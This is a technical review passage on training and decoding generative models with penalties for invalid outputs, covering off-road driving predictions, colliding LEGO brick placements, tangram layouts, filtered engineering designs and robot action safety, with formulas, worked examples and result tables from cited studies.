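Here $p$ is the distribution of real paths, $q$ is the model and $\tilde p$ is an approximation of $p$. The first term is the likelihood loss. The second is high when the model generates paths that are improbable under $\tilde p$. The approximation is used as a check that gives each path a graded score instead of a pass or fail.

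### Densities instead of probabilities

The usual unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is a token's probability, doesn't work for positions on a continuous map. Each position has a probability density, which has to be summed over an area to give a probability. Suppose a model predicts a car's position as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction. The density at its centre is $1/(2\pi \times 0.3^2)$, or 1.77 per square metre. Since 1 − 1.77 is negative, the logarithm is undefined. The same density is 0.000177 per square centimetre, which makes the loss almost zero.

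This problem is worse for whole paths, because a path's density is the product of the densities of its positions. Twelve such positions give a density of about 935, but if the standard deviation is 1 metre instead, they give about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The chance that the car leaves the road is a true probability, however:

$$P_{\text{off}} = \int_{\text{off-road}} p(x)\,dx$$

The loss $-\log(1-P_{\text{off}})$ is therefore well defined. It is the continuous version of Zhang's penalty on the total probability of all forbidden tokens. Real roads have irregular shapes, so a program would usually have to estimate the integral from samples.

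Another option is to sample paths, check them against the map and minimise $\log p(x)$ for any that leave the road. This works with densities above 1. The average update over many samples follows the gradient of $P_{\text{off}}$, by the log-derivative trick described earlier.

#### One path that leaves the road

Suppose the road's edge is 2 metres to the right of its centre. The model predicts a car's sideways position as a bell curve with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, so 15.9% of the probability lies off the road. The program samples a path that ends at $x = 2.5$, and the check flags it because 2.5 is greater than 2. Minimising $\log p(x)$ gives these pushes:

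$$\text{on } \mu:\; -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2} = -1.5, \qquad \text{on } \sigma:\; \frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^3} = -1.25$$

The mean moves towards the centre of the road and the curve narrows. Applying a tenth of each push cuts the off-road probability to 9.4%.

A violation near the middle of the curve mainly makes the model spread its predictions out. If the mean is 1.9 and the sampled path ends at 2.1, the pushes are −0.2 on the mean and +0.96 on the standard deviation. This lowers the density at 2.1 but also moves some predictions further off the road, so the off-road probability falls only from 46.0% to 45.6%. Averaged over many samples, the pushes are −0.40 on the mean and −0.04 on the standard deviation. Because a single sample can differ this much from the average, the program needs many samples per update.

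The push on the mean also has no upper limit, whereas the push on a token's logit never exceeds 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a bad path only 0.2 metres from the mean gives a push of −20. Reusing a stored bad path is riskier because the push grows as the mean moves away from that path. Unless the likelihood term is strong enough, the mean could move off the other side of the road. Capping the gradient and setting a minimum standard deviation would make these updates more stable.

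Likelihood training on densities can be unstable too. For a parked car, the loss keeps falling as the predicted density narrows around the car's position. In *FloMo*, Schöller and Knoll (2021) trained a model directly on path densities and had to add a method to stabilise training.

### Choosing from a list of paths

Densities aren't a problem if the model chooses from a fixed list. Boulton and colleagues used CoverNet, a model that does this. One of its lists for Argoverse has 1,571 paths, selected so that every recorded path in the data used to build it is within 2 metres of one of them. The map determines which of these paths stay on the road, and the training program adds the loss

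$$-\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{on-road}}\log s(a_k)\;-\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{off-road}}\log\bigl(1-s(a_k)\bigr)$$

where $a_k$ is the logit of path $k$ and $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The second sum looks like the unlikelihood loss, but $s(a_k)$ isn't the probability the model gives to the path. If all 1,571 logits were zero, each path would have a probability of 0.06%, and the unlikelihood loss would barely push on it. $s(0)$ is 0.5, so this loss pushes an off-road path's logit down by 0.5. It therefore acts on rare violations that the unlikelihood loss would mostly ignore. It also raises the logit of every on-road path, including those that don't fit the car's speed or direction.

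The added loss increased the share of predictions that stayed on the road, regardless of the amount of training data. The improvement was small for the most probable paths and larger for less probable ones. The loss requires only a map, so the researchers could also train the model on maps before using any recorded driving, which helped a lot when recordings were scarce.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) turned movements into discrete tokens and trained a model to predict the next one, as a language model does. A map check could then list the tokens that would take a car off the road, and the ordinary unlikelihood loss would apply to them. But continuous predictions remain common in strong models. *RetroMotion* (2025), which reported the best results on a Waymo dataset of interacting road users, outputs a continuous distribution for each point of a path.

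### Moving the path back to the road

A program can also use the map to measure how far a path has strayed from the drivable area. In *Diverse Probabilistic Trajectory Forecasting with Admissibility Constraints*, Calem, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2023) converted the map into a grid of values between 0 and 1 based on distance from that area. Their penalty adds up the values at every point of every predicted path. Because the values change gradually, the gradient shows which way to move each point.

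In the example above, such a penalty would pull the path at 2.1 metres leftwards, so on average it would move the mean towards the road. The unlikelihood approach instead lowers the density around a bad path, and the likelihood term determines where the probability goes.

Calem and colleagues combined the penalty with a loss that rewards varied predictions. With the variety loss alone, 8.3% of predicted paths left the drivable area. Adding the penalty cut this to 2.8% and reduced the spread of the endpoints by about 6%. A simpler model with neither loss had a slightly lower rate, 2.5%, but only because nearly all its paths went straight ahead, so a low violation rate alone doesn't show that a model predicts well.

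An off-road penalty may have little effect on a model that only imitates recordings, because such a model rarely generates off-road paths to penalize.

### Rewarding paths in legal lanes

Casas, Gulino and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Prior Knowledge in Precise Multimodal Prediction*, used REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement-learning method built on the log-derivative trick. Their program represents the road as a graph of connected lane segments. It removes connections that would cross a solid line or pass a red light, then finds all the lanes a vehicle can still reach. Each sampled position gets a reward if it is inside those lanes and an equal penalty if it is outside them.

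A second reward concerns the self-driving car's planned route. It scores missed intrusions and false alarms separately because they affect safety differently. If the model misses a car that will enter the route, the planner may accelerate into that car. A false alarm can cause sudden braking.

The researchers compared these rewards with penalties based on distance from the reachable lanes. They trained otherwise identical models on ATG4D, a dataset of real driving, and passed the predictions to the same planner. The first three columns of figures show how often a predicted position was outside the reachable lanes after five seconds, grouped by what the real driver did. The last column shows how often the planned path hit another road user in the recording.

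| Added to training | Going straight | Left turns | Right turns | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 3.33% |
| Distance penalty on the average path | 9.7% | 47.7% | 39.7% | 3.30% |
| Distance penalty on sampled paths | 6.8% | 37.8% | 27.6% | 3.25% |
| Lane reward | 6.7% | 41.6% | 29.8% | 3.00% |
| Lane and route rewards | 6.3% | 39.1% | 28.1% | 2.75% |

The distance penalty on sampled paths kept cars in their lanes during turns slightly better than the rewards did, but barely reduced collisions. Casas and colleagues point out that this penalty pulls each position towards the nearest legal point. On a bend, that can shorten the path and make the car seem slower than it is. At a fork, it can pull the path into the wrong branch. The reward avoids this bias because it doesn't indicate a direction, but it needs many samples.

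With both rewards, the closest of 50 sampled paths was slightly further from the real one, and on left turns the average error rose from 1.39 to 1.60 metres, but the planner had fewer collisions. A model can do well on the closest-of-50 measure by scattering its predictions widely, which makes planning harder. The collision figures are also limited, because the other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car.

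### Learning from invented collisions

Collisions are even rarer in recordings than off-road driving. Liu et al. (2021), in *Social NCE*, therefore created dangerous events artificially and trained models to distinguish them from what really happened. Contrastive losses of this kind usually have the form

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_+$ measures how well the real event matches the model's internal representation of the scene, and each $z_j$ does the same for an invented one. If the real event scores 2 and two invented collisions score 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. The push on each invented event equals its share of the total, here 24% and 9%, so it fades once the model can tell the event apart from the real one. These shares are ordinary probabilities, which avoids the problem with densities.

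The method substantially reduced collision rates in prediction, imitation of recorded behaviour and reinforcement learning. It doesn't require the model to predict a collision first. But it changes the probability of a path only indirectly, through the representation, so it gives less control over how often a particular violation occurs.

### Keeping every path on the road

None of these losses guarantees that a prediction will follow the map. *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction with Structural Constraints* (Zhi, Ott and Ramos, 2021) adds a step similar to constrained decoding. It takes the distribution a model has learned and searches for a similar one that keeps the probability of collisions with the surroundings within a set limit.

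Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, build the constraint into the model. Their program finds the left and right boundaries of each direction in which a vehicle may drive. The model then computes every point of a path as a weighted average of a left boundary point $\ell$ and a right boundary point $r$:

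$$x = w\,\ell + (1-w)\,r, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

If the boundaries are 2 metres either side of the centre, a weight of 0.25 puts the point 1 metre to the right, and no weight can put the point outside the boundaries. Another step limits acceleration and steering to what a vehicle can physically do.

This matters most on unfamiliar roads. Abouelazm and colleagues cite a study in which more than 60% of the paths predicted by leading models left the road after small changes to its shape. In their own test on similarly altered roads, the off-road rate was 66% for a standard model and 1% for theirs. On ordinary Argoverse 2 data, their model predicted final positions better but did slightly worse on the benchmark overall.

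### Drivers who break the rules

A rule that is right for planning can make prediction and simulation less realistic. A planner should never choose to drive off the road, but a prediction model has to predict what other people will do, and some of them break the rules. *LookOut* (2021) gives the example of an impaired driver who runs a red light across the self-driving car's path. Such cases are rare but critical for safety. Traffic simulators also need reckless drivers, to test how a car responds to them.

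Casas and colleagues deal with this by applying the lane reward only when the real driver was in a reachable lane at that moment. If the driver broke the rule, the model isn't penalised for predicting that. In one example, their model correctly predicted that a car would leave the mapped road for an unmapped driveway.

This exemption protects some violations much better than others. Suppose a share $q$ of drivers leave their lane in a given situation, and an unlikelihood loss with weight $\alpha$ penalises that prediction. As shown earlier, training settles at a probability of $q/(1+\alpha)$. If the penalty applies only when the driver stayed in lane, it settles at

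$$\frac{q}{1+\alpha(1-q)}$$

With a weight of 1, the results are:

| Drivers who leave the lane | Predicted, penalty always applies | Predicted, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the car is already drifting across the line) | 45% | 82% |
| 2% (no warning signs) | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The exemption works when there are signs that a driver is about to break the rule. It barely helps when a violation comes without warning, because nearly every similar training example shows a driver who obeyed. The model then predicts these dangerous violations half as often as they happen.

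The lower collision rates in Casas and colleagues' tests are weak evidence about rare offenders, because they are averaged over mostly lawful traffic. A fairer test would evaluate predictions separately for recorded drivers who broke a rule. It also seems sensible to penalise physically impossible paths, such as driving through a building, more heavily than illegal ones. Abouelazm and colleagues' model is more restrictive, because it can never predict that a car will leave the permitted boundaries.

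### When the map is wrong

Recent work still adds map-based losses. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses one loss to penalise paths that leave the road, a second to penalise paths that go against traffic, and a third to encourage variety. It applies all three to every predicted path. Many predictors use "winner takes all" training, which uses the recording to correct only the path closest to the real one, so the others can leave the road without penalty.

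These losses all depend on an accurate map. Some cars now build their maps from sensor data as they drive, and these maps contain errors. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that prediction models typically treat the map as certain even when they treat drivers as unpredictable. If the mapping system mistakenly detects a sharp bend, the model may predict with high confidence that a car will follow it.

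*Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) gives the predictor an estimate of how reliable each part of the map is. This generally improved accuracy, especially for the end of the path. In one example, predicted paths that had crossed the left edge of the road stayed inside it once the predictor received the mapping system's high confidence estimate for that edge.

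The same estimates could make an unlikelihood penalty safer. If a map omits a driveway, the check will flag correct predictions of cars turning into it, and training will make those predictions less likely. Weighting each penalty by the map's estimated reliability at that point would reduce the damage, provided the mapping system is less confident where it is wrong.

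## Brick assemblies and robot actions

A digital model of a toy brick records its shape precisely, so a program can test whether two bricks would overlap. A robot dropping a cup provides much less information, because the failure alone doesn't show which movement caused it.

### Checking a brick before the model places it

*BriConstrain* (Magar, Hertz and colleagues, 2026) used a geometric test to block bad placements before a language model could choose them. The main experiments used BrickNet-14B, a model that turns a caption into a list of LEGO parts. For each part, the model writes the type and colour, then names an earlier part to attach it to (the parent), then describes the attachment, including which connectors join and at what angle.

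The catalogue has over 24,000 parts, so a program can't list every possible placement. It therefore lets the model choose the part and the parent, and controls only how they join:

1. Look up the ways in which this type of part can attach to this type of parent. A table computed in advance lists them, typically about 175 for a pair.
2. Try each attachment in the current build and reject it if the new part would collide with an existing one or use an occupied connector.
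3. Write the remaining attachments as sequences of tokens.
4. As the model writes the attachment, block every token that doesn't lead to one of these sequences.
5. Add the part to the build and continue with the next one.

For example, if a part can attach at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and would hit a wall at 270, the decoder blocks the token for 270. The table covers 96% of the attachments in a separate set of human-designed builds, so the decoder blocks the other 4% even where they would fit.

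#### A parent with no room left

These steps can fail if the model has already chosen a parent with no room for the new part. Magar and colleagues' program then finds no valid placement, so the decoder checks only that the text is well formed. With the placement filter alone, this happened for 7.6% of attachments. All of these attachments collided, and they accounted for 5,408 of the 5,412 invalid parts.

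Repeated sampling doesn't solve this problem. If every position on a parent is blocked, every attempt to attach the part there will fail. Even if the model can choose a different parent on each attempt, a confident model will usually choose the same one. If it gives the blocked parent a probability of 95%, it will choose that parent eight times in a row 66% of the time.

The full method therefore tests the possible parents first and blocks those with no valid attachment. The table shows results for 512 captions, with four builds each. Generation did not use the second collision checker.

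| Method | Collision-free builds | Invalid parts | Collision-free, second checker | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30.9% | 23.7% | 25.7% | 1.00 |
| Up to eight tries per part | 74.3% | 2.7% | 50.8% | 2.14 |
| Placement filter | 47.4% | 7.4% | 39.1% | – |
| Placement filter and parent check | 90.8% | 0.5% | 64.1% | 1.26 |

The method takes less compute than repeated sampling because the program never discards text the model has generated. Most of the remaining invalid parts occurred when no parent had room, because the model chooses the type of part before the program checks anything.

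The second checker finds a much lower share of builds free of collisions, 64.1%. Magar and colleagues acknowledge that both checkers can miss real collisions and report false ones. The decoder's checker shrinks each part slightly and looks for surfaces that cross, while the second represents parts as sets of boxes. The guarantee therefore covers only collisions that the decoder's checker detects. Neither checker tests stability, so a valid build can still fall over.

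The researchers also trained a model on a format that gives positions as numbers and doesn't name the connectors. The method raised this model's share of collision-free builds from 14.6% to 65.2%, compared with 32.8% for eight tries. But it also lowered a score for how well the builds matched their captions, from 0.296 to 0.262. For BrickNet-14B, the caption match and the visual similarity to reference builds hardly changed, which suggests that masking distorted that model's choices very little.

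#### Why a softer penalty worked less well

The decoder can subtract a fixed amount from a token's logit instead of blocking the token. Like unlikelihood training, this makes a bad token less likely but still possible. It would also let the model use a valid attachment that is missing from the table, if the model gave that attachment a high enough probability.

The model often gave high probability to wrong attachments. With a penalty of 1, 18% of the attachments it chose were ones the check had forbidden, and 70% of those parts collided. At the token where it left the permitted attachments, it typically gave more than 99% of its probability to forbidden tokens. Even a penalty of 4 only reduces a probability of 0.993 to about 0.72. Strict blocking gave the best balance of valid and recognisable builds for both models.

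When the model chose an attachment that wasn't in the table, the part collided in only 6% to 26% of cases, so not all of these overrides were mistakes. A training penalty based on this table should therefore apply only to attachments that the collision test rejected, not to every attachment missing from the table.

### Training with rewards instead

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, moved the check from generation to training. Their 2-billion-parameter model receives a three-dimensional shape and writes a list of rectangular bricks that fill it. It first learns from 42,604 stable structures by likelihood training, then generates its own structures and learns from rewards through GRPO.

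The program divides space into small cubes and counts those that more than one brick occupies. If there are $N$ of them, the collision penalty is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \max(-10,\,-2N)$$

The penalty is 6 points for three shared cubes and 10 for five or more. Other rewards encourage the model to match the target shape, connect all the bricks and lay bricks across the joints below them, as in a brick wall.

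The program calculates one total score for the whole structure, so a low score also lowers the probability of well-placed bricks. The researchers didn't test an unlikelihood loss applied only to the overlapping bricks.

The reward-trained model is much faster because it runs without checks. Magar and colleagues report that it takes 58 seconds per build, compared with 895 seconds for the older BrickGPT, which removes bricks and tries again when a structure is unstable. Xu and colleagues report very few collisions, although training alone can't rule them out.

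### Placing shapes one at a time

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and refine all parts of an output together. This suits pictures, where small errors hardly matter, but not layouts in which shapes must touch without overlapping. Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* using tangrams, puzzles in which seven flat pieces must all connect, without overlapping, to form a picture such as a bird.

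Their explanation begins with the share $\mu$ of all possible layouts that satisfy the rules within a small tolerance. If a generator's probability density in that region is at most $K$ times that of uniform guessing, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \le K\mu$$

Connecting seven pieces takes at least six contacts. If each contact must be accurate to within 0.01 of the available range, $\mu$ is roughly $0.01^6$, or one in a trillion. A generator would need a $K$ of about a trillion to produce valid layouts reliably.

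Placing one piece at a time avoids most of this difficulty, because a program can offer only positions where the new piece touches an earlier one exactly, and can block immediate overlaps. Zhao and colleagues combined this masking of invalid positions with PPO reward training and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move.

They also tested a simpler task, fitting rectangles into a region described in words. In the easy version, the rectangles fill less than 30% of the region, and in the hard version they fill at least 70%.

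| Method | Valid tangrams | Rectangles solved, easy | Rectangles solved, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with strong guidance | 4.3% | 97.0% | 15.5% |
| One piece at a time, with mask | 86.4% | 51.5% | 1.5% |
| The same, with reward training | 99.3% | 89.5% | 13.0% |
| The same, with an updated reward model | 99.3% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Search, with mask and updated reward model | 99.3% | 96.0% | 51.0% |

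Generating one piece at a time with a mask accounts for most of the improvement on tangrams, but on rectangles it does worse than diffusion, even with plain reward training. It beats diffusion on average across the two versions only with the updated reward model or search. The mask prevents overlaps but doesn't check whether the remaining pieces will still fit. A rectangle in the middle of the region may be legal and still make the puzzle impossible, much like a parent brick with no room left. Search can avoid these moves because it looks ahead, but it takes much more computation for each layout.

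The updated reward model learns from bad outputs. At first, some generated tangrams earned high scores without resembling their descriptions. The researchers therefore retrained the reward model to give real examples a high score $r$ and generated ones a low score, using this loss for the generated ones:

$$-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

This has the same form as the unlikelihood loss, but it trains the judge. The generator learns only from the judge's scores.

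### Filtering designs with a trained classifier

Sometimes a developer has examples of invalid designs but no check fast enough to run on every output. The developer can then use the examples to train the generator or to train a classifier that filters its outputs. Regenwetter and colleagues compared these options on two artificial problems in which the model generates points on a plane and must avoid certain circular areas.

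Their generator learns from a second network, the discriminator, which classifies points as valid examples, invalid examples or generated points. The generator is trained to produce points that the discriminator classifies as valid examples. The generator doesn't compute the probability of a particular output, so the unlikelihood loss can't apply to it directly. For filtering, the researchers trained ordinary generators on valid points only and discarded any output that a separate classifier rejected.

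| Method | Invalid, first problem | Similarity to real data | Invalid, second problem | Similarity to real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial network | 8.32% | 0.596 | 4.39% | 0.859 |
| Adversarial network trained with invalid examples | 0.40% | 0.700 | 0.73% | 0.830 |
| Ordinary adversarial network, filtered | 0.05% | 0.634 | 0.04% | 0.853 |
| Ordinary diffusion model, filtered | 0.02% | 0.797 | 0.08% | 0.870 |

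The filtered diffusion model did better than the specially trained network on every measure. Only one of the generators trained with invalid examples matched the filtered models' low error rates, and its outputs did not resemble the real data well. This makes sense because recognising a forbidden area is easier than learning to generate everything outside it.

Filtering takes many model calls when valid outputs are rare. If a fraction $v$ of a generator's designs are valid, and each attempt needs one call to the generator and one to the classifier, a valid design takes $2/v$ calls on average. Only about 6% of an ordinary generator's ship hull designs were valid, so a valid hull would take about 33 calls on average, and one valid hull in a thousand would take at least 222.

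Regenwetter and colleagues present the number of calls that filtering takes as a reason to train on invalid designs. But on ship hulls, that training reduced the share of invalid designs only from 94.0% to 92.1%. Most hulls would still need filtering, which would take about 25 calls on average. The researchers tested the classifier's accuracy only on the artificial problems, so it may let more invalid designs through on real engineering tasks.

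The choice of invalid examples also mattered. In one task, the model designed load-bearing structures that had to form a single connected piece. Without invalid examples, 32.8% of its designs had disconnected parts. Using structures with artificial floating patches as invalid examples reduced this to 17.6%, and using disconnected designs from an earlier generator reduced it to 14.8%. This supports collecting a model's own mistakes, although the second set was also about two and a half times as large as the first.

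### Filtering robot actions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug", and outputs movements for a robot. An action's effect depends on the robot's surroundings, so a program can't check the action by reading its tokens alone.

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of motion to predict where each action would take the robot. It blocks any action whose predicted position breaks a rule, such as a rule to stay out of a certain area. This guarantees that the robot follows the rules only if the predictions are accurate. A softer version makes an action more probable the further its predicted position is from breaking a rule. This version allows some violations, but it also lets the robot take actions that SafeDec wrongly classifies as unsafe.

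Rules can also guide the planning of a whole movement. *STeP* (2026) turns requirements on where and when a robot may act into explicit rules for its planner. On object-handling tasks, the robot completed 80% of attempts without breaking a rule, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, an ordinary vision-language-action model. The robot broke at least one rule in 20% of attempts, down from 53%.

An action can be safe and still leave the robot stuck. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call this a safe dead end. In its simplest form, their ideal score for an action is

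$$p(\text{action}) \times P(\text{safe completion} \mid \text{action})$$

where the second factor assumes that the same model continues to control the robot. This is the same correction that masking needs in text generation. For robots it is even harder to compute, because the future also depends on the surroundings.

The practical method estimates the score for a few candidate actions only when an alarm flags the model's first choice for review. Across six test settings, it cut the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the task completion rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. If the alarm misses a dead end, the robot takes the original action.

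In one selected episode, a robot had to find an apple. The original model failed, with a safety cost of 23. A decoder that considered only the safety of the next move stopped early, with a safety cost of 3. The new method reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. A low safety cost can therefore just mean that the robot stopped before finishing the task.

### Steering away from a model of failure

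For many robot tasks, a program can check whether the robot completed the task but has no rule for checking each action. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, used these outcomes to train two action generators that share the part of the network that processes images and language. One learns from successful attempts and from failures that a planning program has corrected, and the other learns to reproduce failures.

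Both generators turn random noise into a short sequence of movements over several steps. At each step, each generator proposes a direction in which to change the movements. If $v_s$ is the success generator's direction and $v_f$ the failure generator's, the robot uses

$$v = v_s - \lambda v_f, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\,(1-\cos(v_s,v_f))$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Suppose the success direction is (1, 0), the failure direction is (0.6, 0.8) and $\alpha$ is 1. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the result is (0.76, −0.32), which bends away from the failure direction.

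If both generators propose the same direction, $\lambda$ is zero. This is useful because successful and failed attempts often begin alike. A robot that drops a cup may have reached for it correctly, and the formula leaves that movement unchanged without anyone having to label it.

Unlikelihood training would lower the probability of failed actions in the model that controls the robot. In this method, no loss penalises the success generator. The failure generator learns by ordinary imitation, and the subtraction happens only while the robot is choosing its movements. A developer can therefore change the strength of the subtraction or turn it off without retraining, but the robot has to run both generators.

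The researchers separated the effect of this guidance from that of the corrected failures in the training data. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate and a spoon in the bowl:

| Training data | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 38.6% | 50.7% |
| Successful attempts and corrected failures | 45.3% | 56.7% |

Guidance added 11 to 12 points in both cases, about twice as much as the corrected data. With unfamiliar objects, the corrected data helped more than guidance. On a fruit-sorting task, it raised success from 10.7% to 54.7%, and the full method reached 64.0%. Too strong a guidance setting reduced success on a cube-stacking task, from 84.7% with $\alpha=1$ to 76.0% with $\alpha=5$.

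In a test with a real robot arm, the same trained model picked up a cube in 25 of 50 trials without guidance and in 46 of 50 with it. This is encouraging, but the test covered one simple task and five starting positions.

### Making a robot less confident when it will fail

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, instead used failed attempts to make a model's confidence indicate whether it is about to fail. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, generates seven tokens for each movement. Godwin defines the model's confidence $c$ as the average probability of the most probable token at each of the seven positions.

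Training pairs a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, after a similar fraction of the total time. The loss is

$$L = \bigl[\max(0,\;0.2-c_{\text{success}}+c_{\text{failure}})\bigr]^2$$

and reaches zero once confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful attempt.

If $m$ is the value inside the square brackets and $p$ is the probability of the top token at one position in the failed attempt, the push on that token's logit is

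$$-\frac{2m}{7}\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose confidence is 0.6 in the successful attempt and 0.7 in the failed one. Then $m$ is 0.3, and Godwin's loss gives a top token with a probability of 0.7 a push of −0.018. The unlikelihood loss would give it a push of −0.7 and keep lowering its probability towards zero. Godwin's loss stops pushing when confidence is 0.8 in the successful attempt and 0.6 in the failed one, so the failed action can remain the model's first choice.

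The test measured how often a failed attempt received a higher risk score than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the same measure of confidence, the result rose from 0.449 before training to 0.733 after, so the model became better at signalling failure. However, the share of tasks it completed fell from 58% to 55% on average.

A small classifier that read the original model's internal state scored 0.644 and left that model's actions unchanged. The trained model's advantage over this classifier could be due to chance. Godwin didn't test whether a robot could use the warning to recover.

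In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a robot model 100 times on each task and trained a small network to predict success from the current images, recent history and a proposed movement. Once the network is trained, the robot model generates two possible movements, and the robot carries out the one with the higher score.

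On four simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, or about 21 more successes in 600 attempts, which could be due to chance. On three tasks with a real robot, it rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. Each decision took only 5.4% longer in simulation, while using GPT-6 Astra as the judge took about ten times as long without a higher success rate. The failures train only the judge, so the method can't help when both candidates are bad.

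None of these robot studies trains a policy with an explicit unlikelihood loss, so there is little direct evidence for using it on robots. The loss could apply to a model like OpenVLA, which chooses among discrete action tokens, and a motion model like the one in *SafeDec* could identify the tokens to penalise. A failed attempt alone doesn't show which actions were at fault, so choosing which to penalise would involve guesswork. Even Godwin's much weaker loss may have discouraged some correct actions in failed attempts, which is one of several untested explanations for the drop in task success.
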